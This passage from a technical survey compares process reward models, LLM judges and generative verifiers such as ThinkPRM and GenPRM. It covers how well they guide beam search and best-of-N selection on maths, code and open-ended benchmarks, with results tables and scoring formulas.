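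On code, only the large judges had a positive h, and only Skywork-Critic 70B's improvement over greedy decoding was statistically significant. The PRM did reasonably well for its size, considering that its training data was all maths. On BigCodeBench, the largest of the three code datasets, the PRM's mean h was close to zero, while Skywork-Critic 70B reached 0.05 when it could read completed responses.

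Judges that chose well among finished responses generally also chose well among unfinished ones. Across the ten judges, mean h in best-of-N and mean h in beam search correlate at 0.91. Zhou and colleagues suggest that both depend on the same judging ability, and recommend the best-of-N test, which takes less compute, as a stand-in for the search. If the correlation holds for newer judges, FARE-20B, which did so well on the stored JETTS responses, should also guide a search much better than the judges in this table.

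### Lookahead

A judge trained only on finished responses may do better if it evaluates only finished responses. With lookahead, the generator completes each partial response by greedy decoding, and the judge ranks the completed versions. The search then continues from the original partial responses. This requires up to ten completions per level.

These are the averages over the six generators on MATH, calculated from the published scores:

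| Evaluator | Partial responses | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.03 | −0.04 |

Lookahead nearly tripled SFR-Judge 70B's h on MATH, but the PRM without lookahead still did slightly better than the judge with it. The judge's overall average was 0.138 with lookahead and about half that without it.

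The effect was less consistent elsewhere. Across all the maths datasets, lookahead helped seven judges and the PRM but slightly hurt the other three judges. In code, it helped five judges and hurt the other five and the PRM, and the changes were smaller. Judges good at ranking finished responses tended to gain from lookahead, while weaker judges tended to do better with partial responses. Zhou and colleagues suggest that partial responses are easier for weak judges to assess because they are short, even though they look unlike the judges' training data.

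Lookahead can also make a good judge less accurate. Solutions A and C to the jacket problem share a correct first step, which raises the price to €100. If greedy decoding continues that step as in solution C, the judge receives a wrong solution and may rank the step low, even though another continuation leads to the correct answer of €75.

### How far the JETTS result reaches

JETTS tested only one PRM, the final model of Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, which specialises in maths. JETTS compared it with ten general-purpose judges that had no training on steps, so the result can't show that writing a verdict is a worse way to score a step than producing a number. Khalifa and colleagues trained a judge specifically to check steps, and it guided searches well.

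JETTS also has no beam search results for ORMs. Lookahead would have given an ORM complete responses to score, so the test was possible. It would have shown how much of the PRM's lead came from scoring each step.

### Correct so far and likely to end correctly

Zhou and colleagues named two qualities, correctness and promise, in the note they added to the prompt. These qualities often occur together, but a search can fail when they don't.

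Take the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5. The answer is 467. Here are two ways to begin:

| Beginning | Correct so far? | Likely to end correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| "List them in order: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, …" | Yes | Not very, because hundreds of numbers remain and one slip spoils the count |
| "There are 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5, which makes 533." | No, this counts the multiples of 15 twice | Possibly, because subtracting the 66 multiples of 15 gives 467 |

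An evaluator that checks for errors would keep the first beginning and drop the second, but the second may be the better choice if the search is meant to reach the right answer.

Whether it is better depends on the generator. A model that never makes slips could finish the list, and one that never rereads its own work would leave the answer at 533. Promise, unlike correctness, depends on the model that will continue the text as well as on the text itself. Human labels for a PRM differ from rollout labels in the same respect, since human labels judge whether a step is correct and rollout labels estimate its promise.

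Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, derive how the two qualities should combine. Suppose a partial solution is correct so far and s is a possible next step. Let P(s) be the probability that the generator writes s, V(s) the probability that s is correct, and Q(s) the probability that the rest of the solution will be correct if s is. The chance that the generator writes s and then completes a correct solution is the product of the three, so among correct solutions that begin this way, each next step appears in proportion to

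P(s) × V(s) × Q(s)

Sampling from the generator already accounts for P(s), because likely steps are sampled more often, so the evaluator should rank by V × Q. Suppose one candidate step restates the problem and has V = 0.99 and Q = 0.20, while another sets up a useful equation and has V = 0.85 and Q = 0.60. The restatement ranks higher on V alone, but the equation ranks higher on the product, 0.51 to 0.20. Fadeeva and colleagues found cases like this in practice, where a model got high step scores for restating the problem or listing its constraints without coming closer to a solution.

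### Searching with each score separately

They then ran the same beam search with two different scores, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct as the generator. For the step score, they used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM that had won in JETTS, and multiplied its scores over all the steps so far. For the future score, they sampled ten continuations of each partial solution taken from Lightman and colleagues' dataset, and trained a second version of that PRM to predict the share that reached the right answer.

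Each search kept five partial solutions and extended each in five ways. The table gives accuracy in percent. ScienceQA and CommonsenseQA are multiple-choice tests, and Knights & Knaves consists of logic puzzles about who is lying.

| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench | ScienceQA | CommonsenseQA | Knights & Knaves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random response | 70.6 | 33.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 44.2 | 47.9 |
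| Majority vote among 25 | 76.5 | 38.7 | 63.4 | 46.6 | 56.0 | 56.2 |
| Vote among 25, weighted by step scores | 80.5 | 43.6 | 67.0 | 49.8 | 56.2 | 59.4 |
| Beam search on the step score | 77.4 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 38.0 | 46.0 |
| Beam search on the future score | 80.1 | 43.8 | 64.8 | 49.9 | 55.0 | 58.7 |

Searching with the step score was clearly better than taking one random response on the two maths sets, but 4 to 11 points worse on the other three. A developer who had chosen this PRM for its JETTS results would have lowered performance on those three sets while generating more than 30 times as much text.

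The future score did better on all five sets, even though its training used only maths problems. The search using the step score also generated 61% more tokens than the search using the future score, as one would expect if it often kept steps that were true but made no progress. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the model that produced the future score had extra training on sampled continuations and the PRM that produced the step score did not.

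Besides discarding good partial solutions during the search, the step scores often ranked a wrong completed solution above one with the right answer. When Fadeeva and colleagues still used step scores to guide the search but chose the final answer by majority vote among the completed solutions, average accuracy rose from 46.0% to 57.0%.

Beam search on the product of the two scores reached 53.6%, better than with the step score alone but worse than with the future score alone, contrary to what the formula above would suggest. A likely reason is that the trained future score already reflects errors in the current step, since a wrong step lowers the share of continuations that succeed. Multiplying the two scores then counts those errors twice.

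### Outcome labels for unfinished solutions

A model can learn, without any rollouts, to estimate the chance that a partial solution will end correctly. An outcome-trained value model is trained like Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, with the final outcome as the label throughout a solution, but it gives a score after each step. Because many training solutions begin in similar ways, its score for a given beginning approaches the fraction of those solutions that end correctly.

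*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* compares such a value model with a PRM trained on human step labels. Both started from Qwen3-4B. Each guided a search in which Qwen3-1.7B wrote the steps. The search kept four partial solutions at each level and generated eight extensions of each. The last column shows how well the same evaluators chose among 8 to 128 finished solutions from Qwen3-1.7B.

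| Evaluator | Beam search, MATH-500 | Beam search, Gaokao | Best-of-N, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on human step labels | 59.8 | 53.3 | 76.0 |
| Outcome-trained value model | 75.2 | 64.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 74.0 | 55.6 | 79.9 |
| Reasoning state propagation | 78.6 | 65.8 | 78.3 |

The PRM trained on human labels was almost as good as the value model at choosing among finished solutions, but 15 points worse in the search on MATH-500. With this PRM, the search scored 59.8%, below the 65.8% that the generator scored with a single response. The value model roughly matched the larger Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on MATH-500 and beat it by 9 points on Gaokao, a set of questions from Chinese university entrance exams.

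Differences in training data may account for some of the gap. The human labels were a fifth of Lightman and colleagues' dataset, and the outcome labels came from a separate, newer collection. But the PRM had not simply learned less, because in a related comparison the model that was slightly better at finding errors was much worse at guiding a search. A version of the paper's own method trained only on step labels had an F1 of 58.3 at finding the first wrong step, compared with 56.2 for a version trained only on outcomes. In beam search, the step-label version averaged 59.7% over the two datasets and the outcome version averaged 69.5%.

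The method in the last row of the table uses both kinds of label. It treats a partial solution as either sound or containing an unresolved error. For each new step, the model estimates the probability b that the step breaks a sound solution and the probability f that it fixes a faulty one. If p is the probability that the solution was sound before the step, the probability afterwards is

p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f

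In the counting example, the solution that reaches 533 might have p = 0.10. If the next step subtracts the 66 multiples of 15, the model might estimate b = 0.02 and f = 0.90. The new value is 0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.91, so the score rises when the step corrects the error. A product of step scores can't rise, because each new factor is below 1.

Step labels train p after each step, and outcome labels train p after the last step. Each p depends on those before it, so the outcome label also affects how the model scores earlier steps. Training on both kinds of label gave 72.2% accuracy in beam search and an F1 of 65.8. With f fixed at zero, so that no error could be repaired, beam search accuracy fell to 68.9%.

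### Why a larger search can do worse

In best-of-N, the evaluator chooses once from all the complete responses, whereas beam search discards partial solutions at each level and cannot recover them. If each cut independently has a 0.95 probability of keeping at least one promising candidate, the probability that one survives ten cuts is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

The early cuts are probably the riskiest. At the first cut, the evaluator has only one line of each candidate to judge, and it may discard the only promising one. If that line survives, it gets two extensions, then up to four and eight, so its descendants can soon fill most of the ten places and losing one matters little. A bad line that the evaluator overrates can multiply in the same way, until all the remaining candidates share its mistake.

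More candidates also give the evaluator more chances to make a serious error. Suppose half the candidates are bad and each bad one has a 5% chance of scoring higher than every good one. The chance that a bad candidate scores highest is then about 10% with four candidates and 81% with 64. Fadeeva and colleagues saw this kind of decline when they enlarged the search from one partial solution with one extension to eight with eight extensions each. On 100 MATH problems, beam search remained competitive with other methods. On ScienceQA, search guided by the step score began to get worse at three by three, and on OlympiadBench at about five by five. They link the decline to overestimation bias, the tendency of the highest of many noisy scores to be too high. Dalal and colleagues had described this bias in beam search earlier in 2026.

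*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* also shows that the effect of sampling more extensions depends on the evaluator. When the number of extensions per partial solution increased from 4 to 12, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 76.0% to 79.8% with the paper's own method but fell from 62.3% to 61.4% with the PRM trained on human labels.

One remedy is to choose steps partly at random instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. In Fadeeva and colleagues' own method, the generator proposes one step at a time, and a program accepts it with probability (V × Q)^α, using the trained future score for Q. With α = 10, a step with V = 0.98 and Q = 0.90 is accepted 28% of the time, and one with V = 0.90 and Q = 0.60 is accepted 0.2% of the time. After five rejections, the program draws one of the five at random, favouring those with higher scores. It builds five solutions independently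 this way and takes a majority vote.

An overrated step can then ruin one solution without spreading to the others. The method averaged 63.1% on the five datasets, compared with 58.7% for beam search on the future score and 59.4% for the weighted vote, which generated about as many tokens. The advantage depends on α. The average was 59.5% with α = 1, about the same as the weighted vote, but rose to 61.9% with α = 5 and 62.5% with α = 20.

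### Open-ended questions

The searches so far were all on tasks whose answers a program can check. Zhang, Li and colleagues also ran beam search on their open-ended questions in medicine and science. At each level, a judge read the question, its rubric and each partial response, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the response was to become a good one, so the rating reflected promise more than correctness. The smallest search sampled four continuations per level and kept one, and the largest sampled 20 and kept five. The table gives the average rubric score of the final responses.

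| Generator and subject | Judge | Direct answer | 4, keep 1 | 8, keep 2 | 20, keep 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | gpt-oss-20B | 36.5 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.5 | 41.5 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | gpt-oss-20B | 55.1 | 40.5 | 45.4 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 55.1 | 45.7 | 49.1 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine | gpt-oss-20B | 26.4 | 30.7 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
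| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 26.4 | 38.1 | 46.4 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | gpt-oss-20B | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.6 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 52.2 | 53.0 | 61.9 | 66.0 |

A larger search gave better responses in every row, which was not true of searches guided by the step score outside maths. In medicine, the largest search with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge nearly doubled the score of the 1.5-billion-parameter generator.

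With Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, however, all six searches did worse than letting the model answer directly. The smallest search lost up to 15 points, and the largest came close to the direct answer. Best-of-N with the same two judges and rubrics improved on the direct answer in every setting, so the judges could recognise good science answers once they were complete.

Zhang, Li and colleagues don't explain the exception. One possibility is that most of the points in a rubric appear late in a long answer, so the judge favours openings that mention a few of them early over openings that lead to a fuller explanation. The smallest searches may also have done worse because they kept only one partial response and so couldn't recover from a wrong choice. The experiment can't isolate this effect, because the number of continuations and the number of partial responses kept rose together.

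## Judges trained to check each step

The ten judges that lost to a PRM in Zhou and colleagues' beam search had not been trained to check steps. Experiments with judges that have been suggest that the ten lost more because they lacked this training than because they wrote verdicts. When two models learn from the same step labels, the one that writes out its checks finds errors much better than the one that gives only a verdict, but this doesn't always make it better at choosing among responses.

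### Prompting without training

Khalifa and colleagues began with four reasoning models that had not been trained as judges. Each model critiqued every step of solutions from OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, and ended with "yes" or "no". This was easier than the benchmark's usual task of finding the first mistake, because the model only had to decide whether a solution contained one.

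Even so, many checks ended without a usable verdict. The failure rate for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was 13% on OlympiadBench and 19% on Omni-MATH, and for the 1.5-billion-parameter version it was more than half. In one case, the 14B model was checking a solution about a continued fraction (an endless nest of fractions with a single value). It found a real algebra mistake in step 6 and wrote that the solution was flawed from there on, which was enough for a verdict. Then it started solving the problem itself, got √2 by algebra and about 2.414 by a faulty numerical estimate, and got stuck in a loop trying to reconcile the two.

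A judge can also give a verdict that its own critique doesn't support. On a geometry problem, the same model marked two of the steps as doubtful but accepted the solution because it judged the final answer to be right.

Slight rewording changed F1 by 3 or 4 points, but asking for a different kind of verdict changed it much more. The table gives F1 for detecting whether a solution contains a mistake. Random guessing scores 39.1 on OlympiadBench and 32.7 on Omni-MATH.

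| Verdict requested | QwQ-32B-Preview, OlympiadBench | QwQ-32B-Preview, Omni-MATH | R1-Distill-14B, OlympiadBench | R1-Distill-14B, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no for the whole solution | 50.6 | 55.5 | 72.8 | 67.8 |
| The first wrong step, then yes or no | 65.4 | 69.0 | 77.7 | 76.6 |
| A verdict on every step | 40.1 | 36.6 | 73.3 | 71.4 |

When QwQ-32B-Preview had to give a verdict on every step, it did little better than guessing.

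### ThinkPRM

Khalifa and colleagues then trained the same models to check steps. They call the result ThinkPRM. It is a generative process verifier, and its training examples come from a stronger model's own checks:

1. They took solutions, some of them incomplete, from Lightman and colleagues' dataset, in which people had labelled every step.
2. They prompted QwQ-32B-Preview to criticize each step, mark it correct or incorrect, and stop at the first incorrect one. It wrote four checks of each solution.
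3. They discarded any check with a missing verdict, a verdict that differed from the human label, or more than 4,096 tokens. About one in five checks had a verdict for every step and matched all the labels.
4. They stopped at 1,000 checks, which contained about 8,000 step labels, and fine-tuned each model on the text. This took an hour and a half on one GPU for the 14B model.

To score a solution, ThinkPRM first writes its check. A program then adds the question "Is the solution correct?" and compares the probabilities ThinkPRM assigns to "yes" and "no". This gives one score for the whole solution, or for a partial one during a search, so step scores do not have to be combined by a rule such as taking their minimum or product.

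A check of a flawed solution is unlikely to pass the filter in step 3 by luck, because it has to identify the first wrong step. The filter is weaker for correct solutions, since a careless check that approves every step will pass. About half of the 1,000 checks are of flawed solutions, which should keep the model from learning to approve everything.

A looser filter, which tested only the verdict on the whole solution, kept 128,000 checks, while the strict one kept 65,000. The 1.5B model still became a better verifier when trained on the smaller set. With rollout labels from *Math-Shepherd*, it scored 75.8 and 76.5 on the two parts of ProcessBench, about the same as with human labels.

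The table shows F1 before and after training, on the same yes-or-no task as before:

| Model | OlympiadBench, prompted | OlympiadBench, trained | Omni-MATH, prompted | Omni-MATH, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 5.0 | 76.3 | 5.4 | 75.7 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 44.8 | 73.4 | 45.7 | 74.0 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 72.8 | 87.3 | 67.8 | 85.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 73.1 | 55.5 | 73.2 |

Unusable verdicts fell to between 1% and 2.4% for the three distilled models, but QwQ-32B-Preview still gave them on 15% of the OlympiadBench solutions. The table somewhat overstates the benefit of training, because its "prompted" columns use the plain yes-or-no prompt. Asking the 14B model for the first wrong step had already raised its scores to 77.7 and 76.6, and training added 9 or 10 points to those.

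### ThinkPRM against a scalar PRM

To compare written checks with numerical scores, Khalifa and colleagues trained a scalar PRM from ThinkPRM's base model on all 712,000 step labels in the human-labelled dataset, about 90 times as many as ThinkPRM used.

| Test | Problems | Generator | Result for ThinkPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, MATH-500 | 100 | Qwen2.5-14B | Equal or better at every N |
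| Best-of-N, AIME 2024 | 30 | Qwen2.5-32B | Equal or better |
| Beam search, MATH-500 | 100 | Llama-3.2-3B | Better |
| Best-of-N, GPQA physics | 86 | Qwen2.5-32B | 8 points better |
| Best-of-N, LiveCodeBench | 200 | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4.5 points better |

The beam search result is the most relevant to JETTS, where judges had guided the search less well than PRMs. A 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM guided beam search better than the scalar PRM of the same size. It also beat a larger public PRM, RLHFlow-Deepseek, by more than 7 points at every search size. Averaging four checks per partial solution added another 5 points or more.

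ThinkPRM's lead is less certain on science and code, where it is about seven physics questions and nine programming problems. The scalar PRM got much worse when choosing among 32 physics answers. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM that won in JETTS, also did poorly on the programming problems. All three evaluators were trained to check steps only in maths, but ThinkPRM was trained on far fewer examples. When Khalifa and colleagues trained it on 65,000 checks instead of 1,000, it improved on MATH-500 but got worse outside maths. Its advantage on unfamiliar subjects may therefore come partly from its small training set, and not only from its written reasoning.

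Part of the gap may also come from how Khalifa and colleagues scored solutions with the scalar PRM. They used its score for the last step as the score for the whole solution, which works poorly for PRMs trained on human labels.

Most of the best-of-N tests used a weighted vote. They added up the scores of all the responses that gave the same answer and chose the answer with the highest total. A common answer can win this vote even if the evaluator ranks individual responses badly, so differences between evaluators tend to shrink. Only the AIME test kept the single highest-scoring response.

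ThinkPRM was trained on short solutions with clearly separated steps, but it also selected better than the scalar PRM among long chains of thought from Qwen3-1.7B, which contain detours and corrections. It identified the individual steps in these chains by itself. One weakness is that after ThinkPRM marks one step as wrong, it becomes more likely to mark later steps as wrong even when they are sound. Khalifa and colleagues call this step label interference.

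### GenPRM and code execution

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, trained a judge that can test a step by running code. For each step, the judge writes an analysis and then a short Python script. A program runs the script and returns the output, and the judge then gives its verdict. The step's score is the probability that the verdict is "Yes". (Despite the similar name, GenPRM is unrelated to GenRM, the verifier that checks whole solutions.)

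In an example from the extended version, *GenPRM* (2025), running code helped catch a wrong step. The solution had replaced cos 86° with sin 2° instead of the correct sin 4°. GenPRM's written analysis approved the step, but its script printed "False" when it compared the two expressions. GenPRM first treated rounding as a possible cause, then compared the values, about 0.070 and 0.035, and rejected the step.

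The step labels come from rollouts, but instead of *Math-Shepherd*'s hard labels, Zhao and colleagues used labels that depend on how much each step changes the chance of success:

P = (success rate after the step) / (success rate before the step)

A step counts as right if P is at least 0.8. In solution C of the jacket problem, the success rate was 0.75 after step 1 and 0.125 after step 2. For step 2, P = 0.125/0.75 ≈ 0.17, so this rule labels it "wrong", whereas *Math-Shepherd*'s hard label for it was "right".

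This change raised F1 on ProcessBench from 73.2 to 75.2. A threshold of 1.0 gave only 72.3. Success rates estimated from a limited number of completions are noisy, so a threshold of 1.0 probably marks many sound steps as wrong because they seem to lower the success rate slightly.

Zhao and colleagues had QwQ-32B write the analyses and scripts for training. They threw out a solution if the model's verdict on any step disagreed with the rollout label. This removed about half of the solutions and left 23,000. The table gives F1 for finding the first wrong step, averaged over all four parts of ProcessBench:

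| Evaluator | Training examples | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B model trained on GenPRM's labels, without writing | 23,000 | 60.0 |
| GenPRM-7B, one check | 23,000 | 75.2 |
| GenPRM-7B, eight checks averaged | 23,000 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | about 344,000 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | about 344,000 | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-32B, eight checks averaged | 23,000 | 82.6 |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | None for judging | 83.7 |

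The first two rows are the clearest evidence that writing out an evaluation didn't limit judges' performance. With the same labels, the model that wrote out its checks scored 15 points higher than the one that answered only "Yes" or "No". A scalar PRM of the same size came within two points of GenPRM's single check, but it used about 15 times as many examples.

QwQ-32B, which wrote GenPRM's training examples, was not trained as a judge, but it scored higher than every version of GenPRM (last row). GenPRM's training therefore seems to have transferred much of an existing skill to smaller models instead of creating a new one.

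Running code contributed little. With eight checks, the version trained on both written analyses and code scored 80.5, compared with 78.8 for written analyses alone and 69.6 for code alone.

Zhao and colleagues also tested GenPRM in best-of-N selection. It chose better responses than the other PRMs on problems from the AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 competitions, whether the responses came from a Qwen maths model or from Gemma-3-12B.

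### Checking one step at a time without training

QwQ-32B's high score suggests that a capable reasoning model may need only a better procedure. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Process Evaluators* tested this idea in 2025. Kim, Wu and colleagues published the final version in 2026 as *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*.

They prompted each judge in two ways. In the first, the judge read the whole solution at once, wrote one critique and named the first wrong step. In the second, the judge worked step by step, with a separate call for each step. Each call showed it only the problem and the solution up to that step, and it decided whether that step was correct. The first step it rejected became its answer. In the second call for solution C, the judge would see the problem and steps 1 and 2, and would assess only step 2.

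These are the F1 scores on ProcessBench. A vote means that the judge wrote several critiques and a program took the most common verdict.

| Judge | At once | At once, vote of eight | Step by step | Step by step, with votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |

R1-Distill-32B's lead over the 72-billion-parameter PRM, which scored 78.3, was 0.3 points step by step and 4.5 points with votes.

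The solutions have 7.56 steps on average, so checking each step takes about as many calls as a vote among eight critiques of the whole solution. Checking each step worked better for all three judges, but for R1-Distill-32B the difference was only 0.8 points. Combining both methods, with eight votes on every step, would take about 60 calls per solution.

QwQ-32B-Preview benefited most. It had done little better than guessing when Khalifa and colleagues asked it for verdicts on all the steps in one response. With a separate call for each step, it scored 70.3 on OlympiadBench and 69.8 on Omni-MATH, even though it now had to find the first wrong step. It could evidently recognise many errors, but not while giving many verdicts in one long check.

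### Learning to check steps from final answers

A judge may not need step labels to learn to check steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had a model write its reasoning, then a verdict on each step, and finally a verdict on the whole solution. During reinforcement learning, the model got a reward of 1 if the final verdict was right and 0 otherwise, so the reward did not depend directly on the step verdicts. A model that checks the steps carefully will more often be right about the solution, so the training should reinforce careful checking.

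Training on 3,200 labelled solutions raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's F1 on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude 4.7 Opus scored 79.4 and 79.3 as prompted judges in the same comparison, and OpenAI's older o1-mini scored 87.9.

Fan and colleagues derive a lower limit, in bits, on how much the written reasoning must reveal about which steps are right:

information about the steps ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

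The first term is the uncertainty about D, whether the solution is right, given only R, the model's internal representation before it writes. The second is the binary entropy of P_e, the rate at which the final verdict is wrong. The third is the uncertainty about D that would remain if Y, the correct step labels, were also known. Suppose the first term is 1 bit, as when half of the solutions are right and R gives no information about which. If 5% of the verdicts are wrong, the second term is 0.29 bits. If the third is 0.20 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 1 − 0.29 − 0.20 = 0.51 bits of information about the steps.

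The guarantee weakens when the steps are poor predictors of the outcome. This could explain why the same training helped less on agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over several turns. Accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1% on those tasks. Solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps weaken the guarantee in the same way.

In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also use reinforcement learning, but they reward the judge for each step verdict that matches a rollout label, and argue that this direct feedback is critical. They report that fine-tuning on a fixed set of filtered checks, as in ThinkPRM and GenPRM, soon stops helping. GenPRM's results partly fit this, since training on the full dataset instead of half of it raised F1 only from 74.5 to 75.2. Fan and colleagues' result makes it doubtful that step labels are necessary, but they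 didn't include StepWiser in their ProcessBench comparison, so it's still unclear which kind of reward works better.

### Finding errors and selecting responses

A judge can score badly on ProcessBench and still be useful for selection, because best-of-N doesn't require it to locate errors. If a judge marks step 3 of solution C as the first error instead of step 2, it gets no credit on ProcessBench, but it still rejects a wrong solution. ThinkPRM-14B may be an example. On two parts of the benchmark, it scored 87.3 and 85.7 when it only had to detect whether a solution contained a mistake, but 53.9 and 52.9 in Fan and colleagues' comparison, which required it to identify the first wrong step.

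F1 also combines the ability to find the first error in a flawed solution with the ability to approve a sound one, and the two can affect selection differently. *GenPRM* reports that on OlympiadBench, GenPRM-7B found the first error in 68.3% of flawed solutions, compared with 55.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, but approved only 76.6% of sound solutions, compared with 85.5% for the Qwen model. GenPRM-7B has the higher F1, but if only one of ten responses is correct, rejecting that response can harm selection more than missing an error in one of the others.

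A strict judge may also reject a response for a real error that didn't affect the answer. Kim and colleagues examined 90 responses with correct final answers in which R1-Distill-7B had flagged a step. The first flagged step was wrong in 44.4% of them and sound in the rest. When the step was wrong, the judge was right about the reasoning, but a best-of-N test that checks only final answers would still count the rejection against it.

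This may explain why R1-Distill-32B found errors on ProcessBench best when it judged step by step, but selected responses slightly better in best-of-8 when it judged each one as a whole. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends measuring both error detection and response selection.

ProcessBench also covers only maths, and in Lee and colleagues' tests across many subjects, generative process verifiers selected poorly.

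## Scoring the whole response or every step under matched training

Most comparisons between evaluators change the size, base model and training data along with the scoring method. Lee and colleagues kept more of these factors fixed by training four evaluators on the same base models and pool of solutions: an ORM, a PRM, a generative outcome verifier (which writes out a check of the solution and gives one verdict) and a generative process verifier (which gives a verdict on each step). In maths, the PRM beat the ORM. Across 14 subjects, the two performed about the same, and the generative outcome verifier beat all the others.

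### How the four evaluators were matched

For maths, Lee and colleagues used the solutions that people had labelled step by step for Lightman and colleagues. The base models were the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of R1-Distill-Qwen. An ORM normally learns from the answer key, but here a solution counted as correct only if people had approved every step, so the ORM and the PRM learned from the same human judgements.

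For the other subjects, they used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions in 14 subjects including law, health and engineering. The solutions and step labels came from *VersaPRM* (2025), which had used them to train PRMs. Llama-3.1-8B had generated about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 training questions. The outcome labels came from the answer key. For the step labels, Llama-3.1-70B was given the correct answer and identified the first bad step in each solution. Its prompt defined a bad step as one that was wrong, hard to verify or off topic, or that led to a dead end.

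QwQ-32B wrote four checks of each solution as training data for the generative verifiers, and a consensus filter removed the checks whose verdicts disagreed with the labels. At test time, each generative verifier's score was an average over 16 checks in maths and ten in the other subjects.

### Results in maths and in 14 subjects

In maths, the evaluators chose among 16 solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each problem from GSM8K and MATH. The PRM beat the ORM, and the smaller ORM did worse than the majority vote. Both generative verifiers beat both scalar models, with the outcome verifier slightly ahead of the process verifier. These results agree with what Lightman and colleagues found for PRMs and what Khalifa and colleagues found for written checks.

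On MMLU-Pro, the evaluators chose among solutions by five generators to 2,063 new questions. This table gives best-of-16 accuracy in percent, with evaluators built on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B:

| Generator | Majority vote | ORM | PRM | Generative outcome verifier | Generative process verifier | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 84.2 |
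| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 85.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 90.2 |

The generative outcome verifier beat the next best evaluator by 2 to 5 points with every generator, though it took more than 100 times as long per solution as the ORM. The ORM and the PRM were never more than a point apart. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with two 8-billion-parameter base models.

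They call the generative process verifier "not competitive", which is too harsh for 16 samples. With that many, it averaged 65.5% over the five generators, about the same as the ORM (65.6%) and the PRM (65.4%). With four samples, it averaged 60.9%, behind the ORM's 62.5% and the PRM's 62.1%, probably because it wrongly rejects many correct solutions. Those rejections matter more with four candidates because another correct solution is less likely to get through. Even with 16 samples, it was 3.7 points behind the generative outcome verifier.

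The generative outcome verifier also did well in medicine and law. Lee and colleagues took the evaluators they had trained on MMLU-Pro and tested them on medical exam questions from MedQA and law exam questions from LEXam, using solutions by SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-2-9B. Both generative verifiers clearly beat both scalar models. The generative outcome verifier beat the generative process verifier on SmolLM3-3B's solutions and roughly tied with it on Gemma-2-9B's. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the generative outcome verifier was again the best of the four.

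Scalar models seem to need more training examples than generative ones. When Lee and colleagues trained separate evaluators for each MMLU-Pro subject, the ORM and the PRM were much less accurate than the versions trained on all 14 subjects. The generative verifiers lost little accuracy, and improved in some subjects.

Scoring steps helped in maths but not elsewhere. To explain the difference, Lee and colleagues point to long solutions, solutions that recover from a mistake, and problems with the step labels.

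### More steps, more chances to reject a correct solution

Suppose an evaluator accepts a solution only if it approves every step, and approves each correct step with probability 0.98, independently of the others. A fully correct solution then passes with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, if it has ten steps and 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, if it has fifty.

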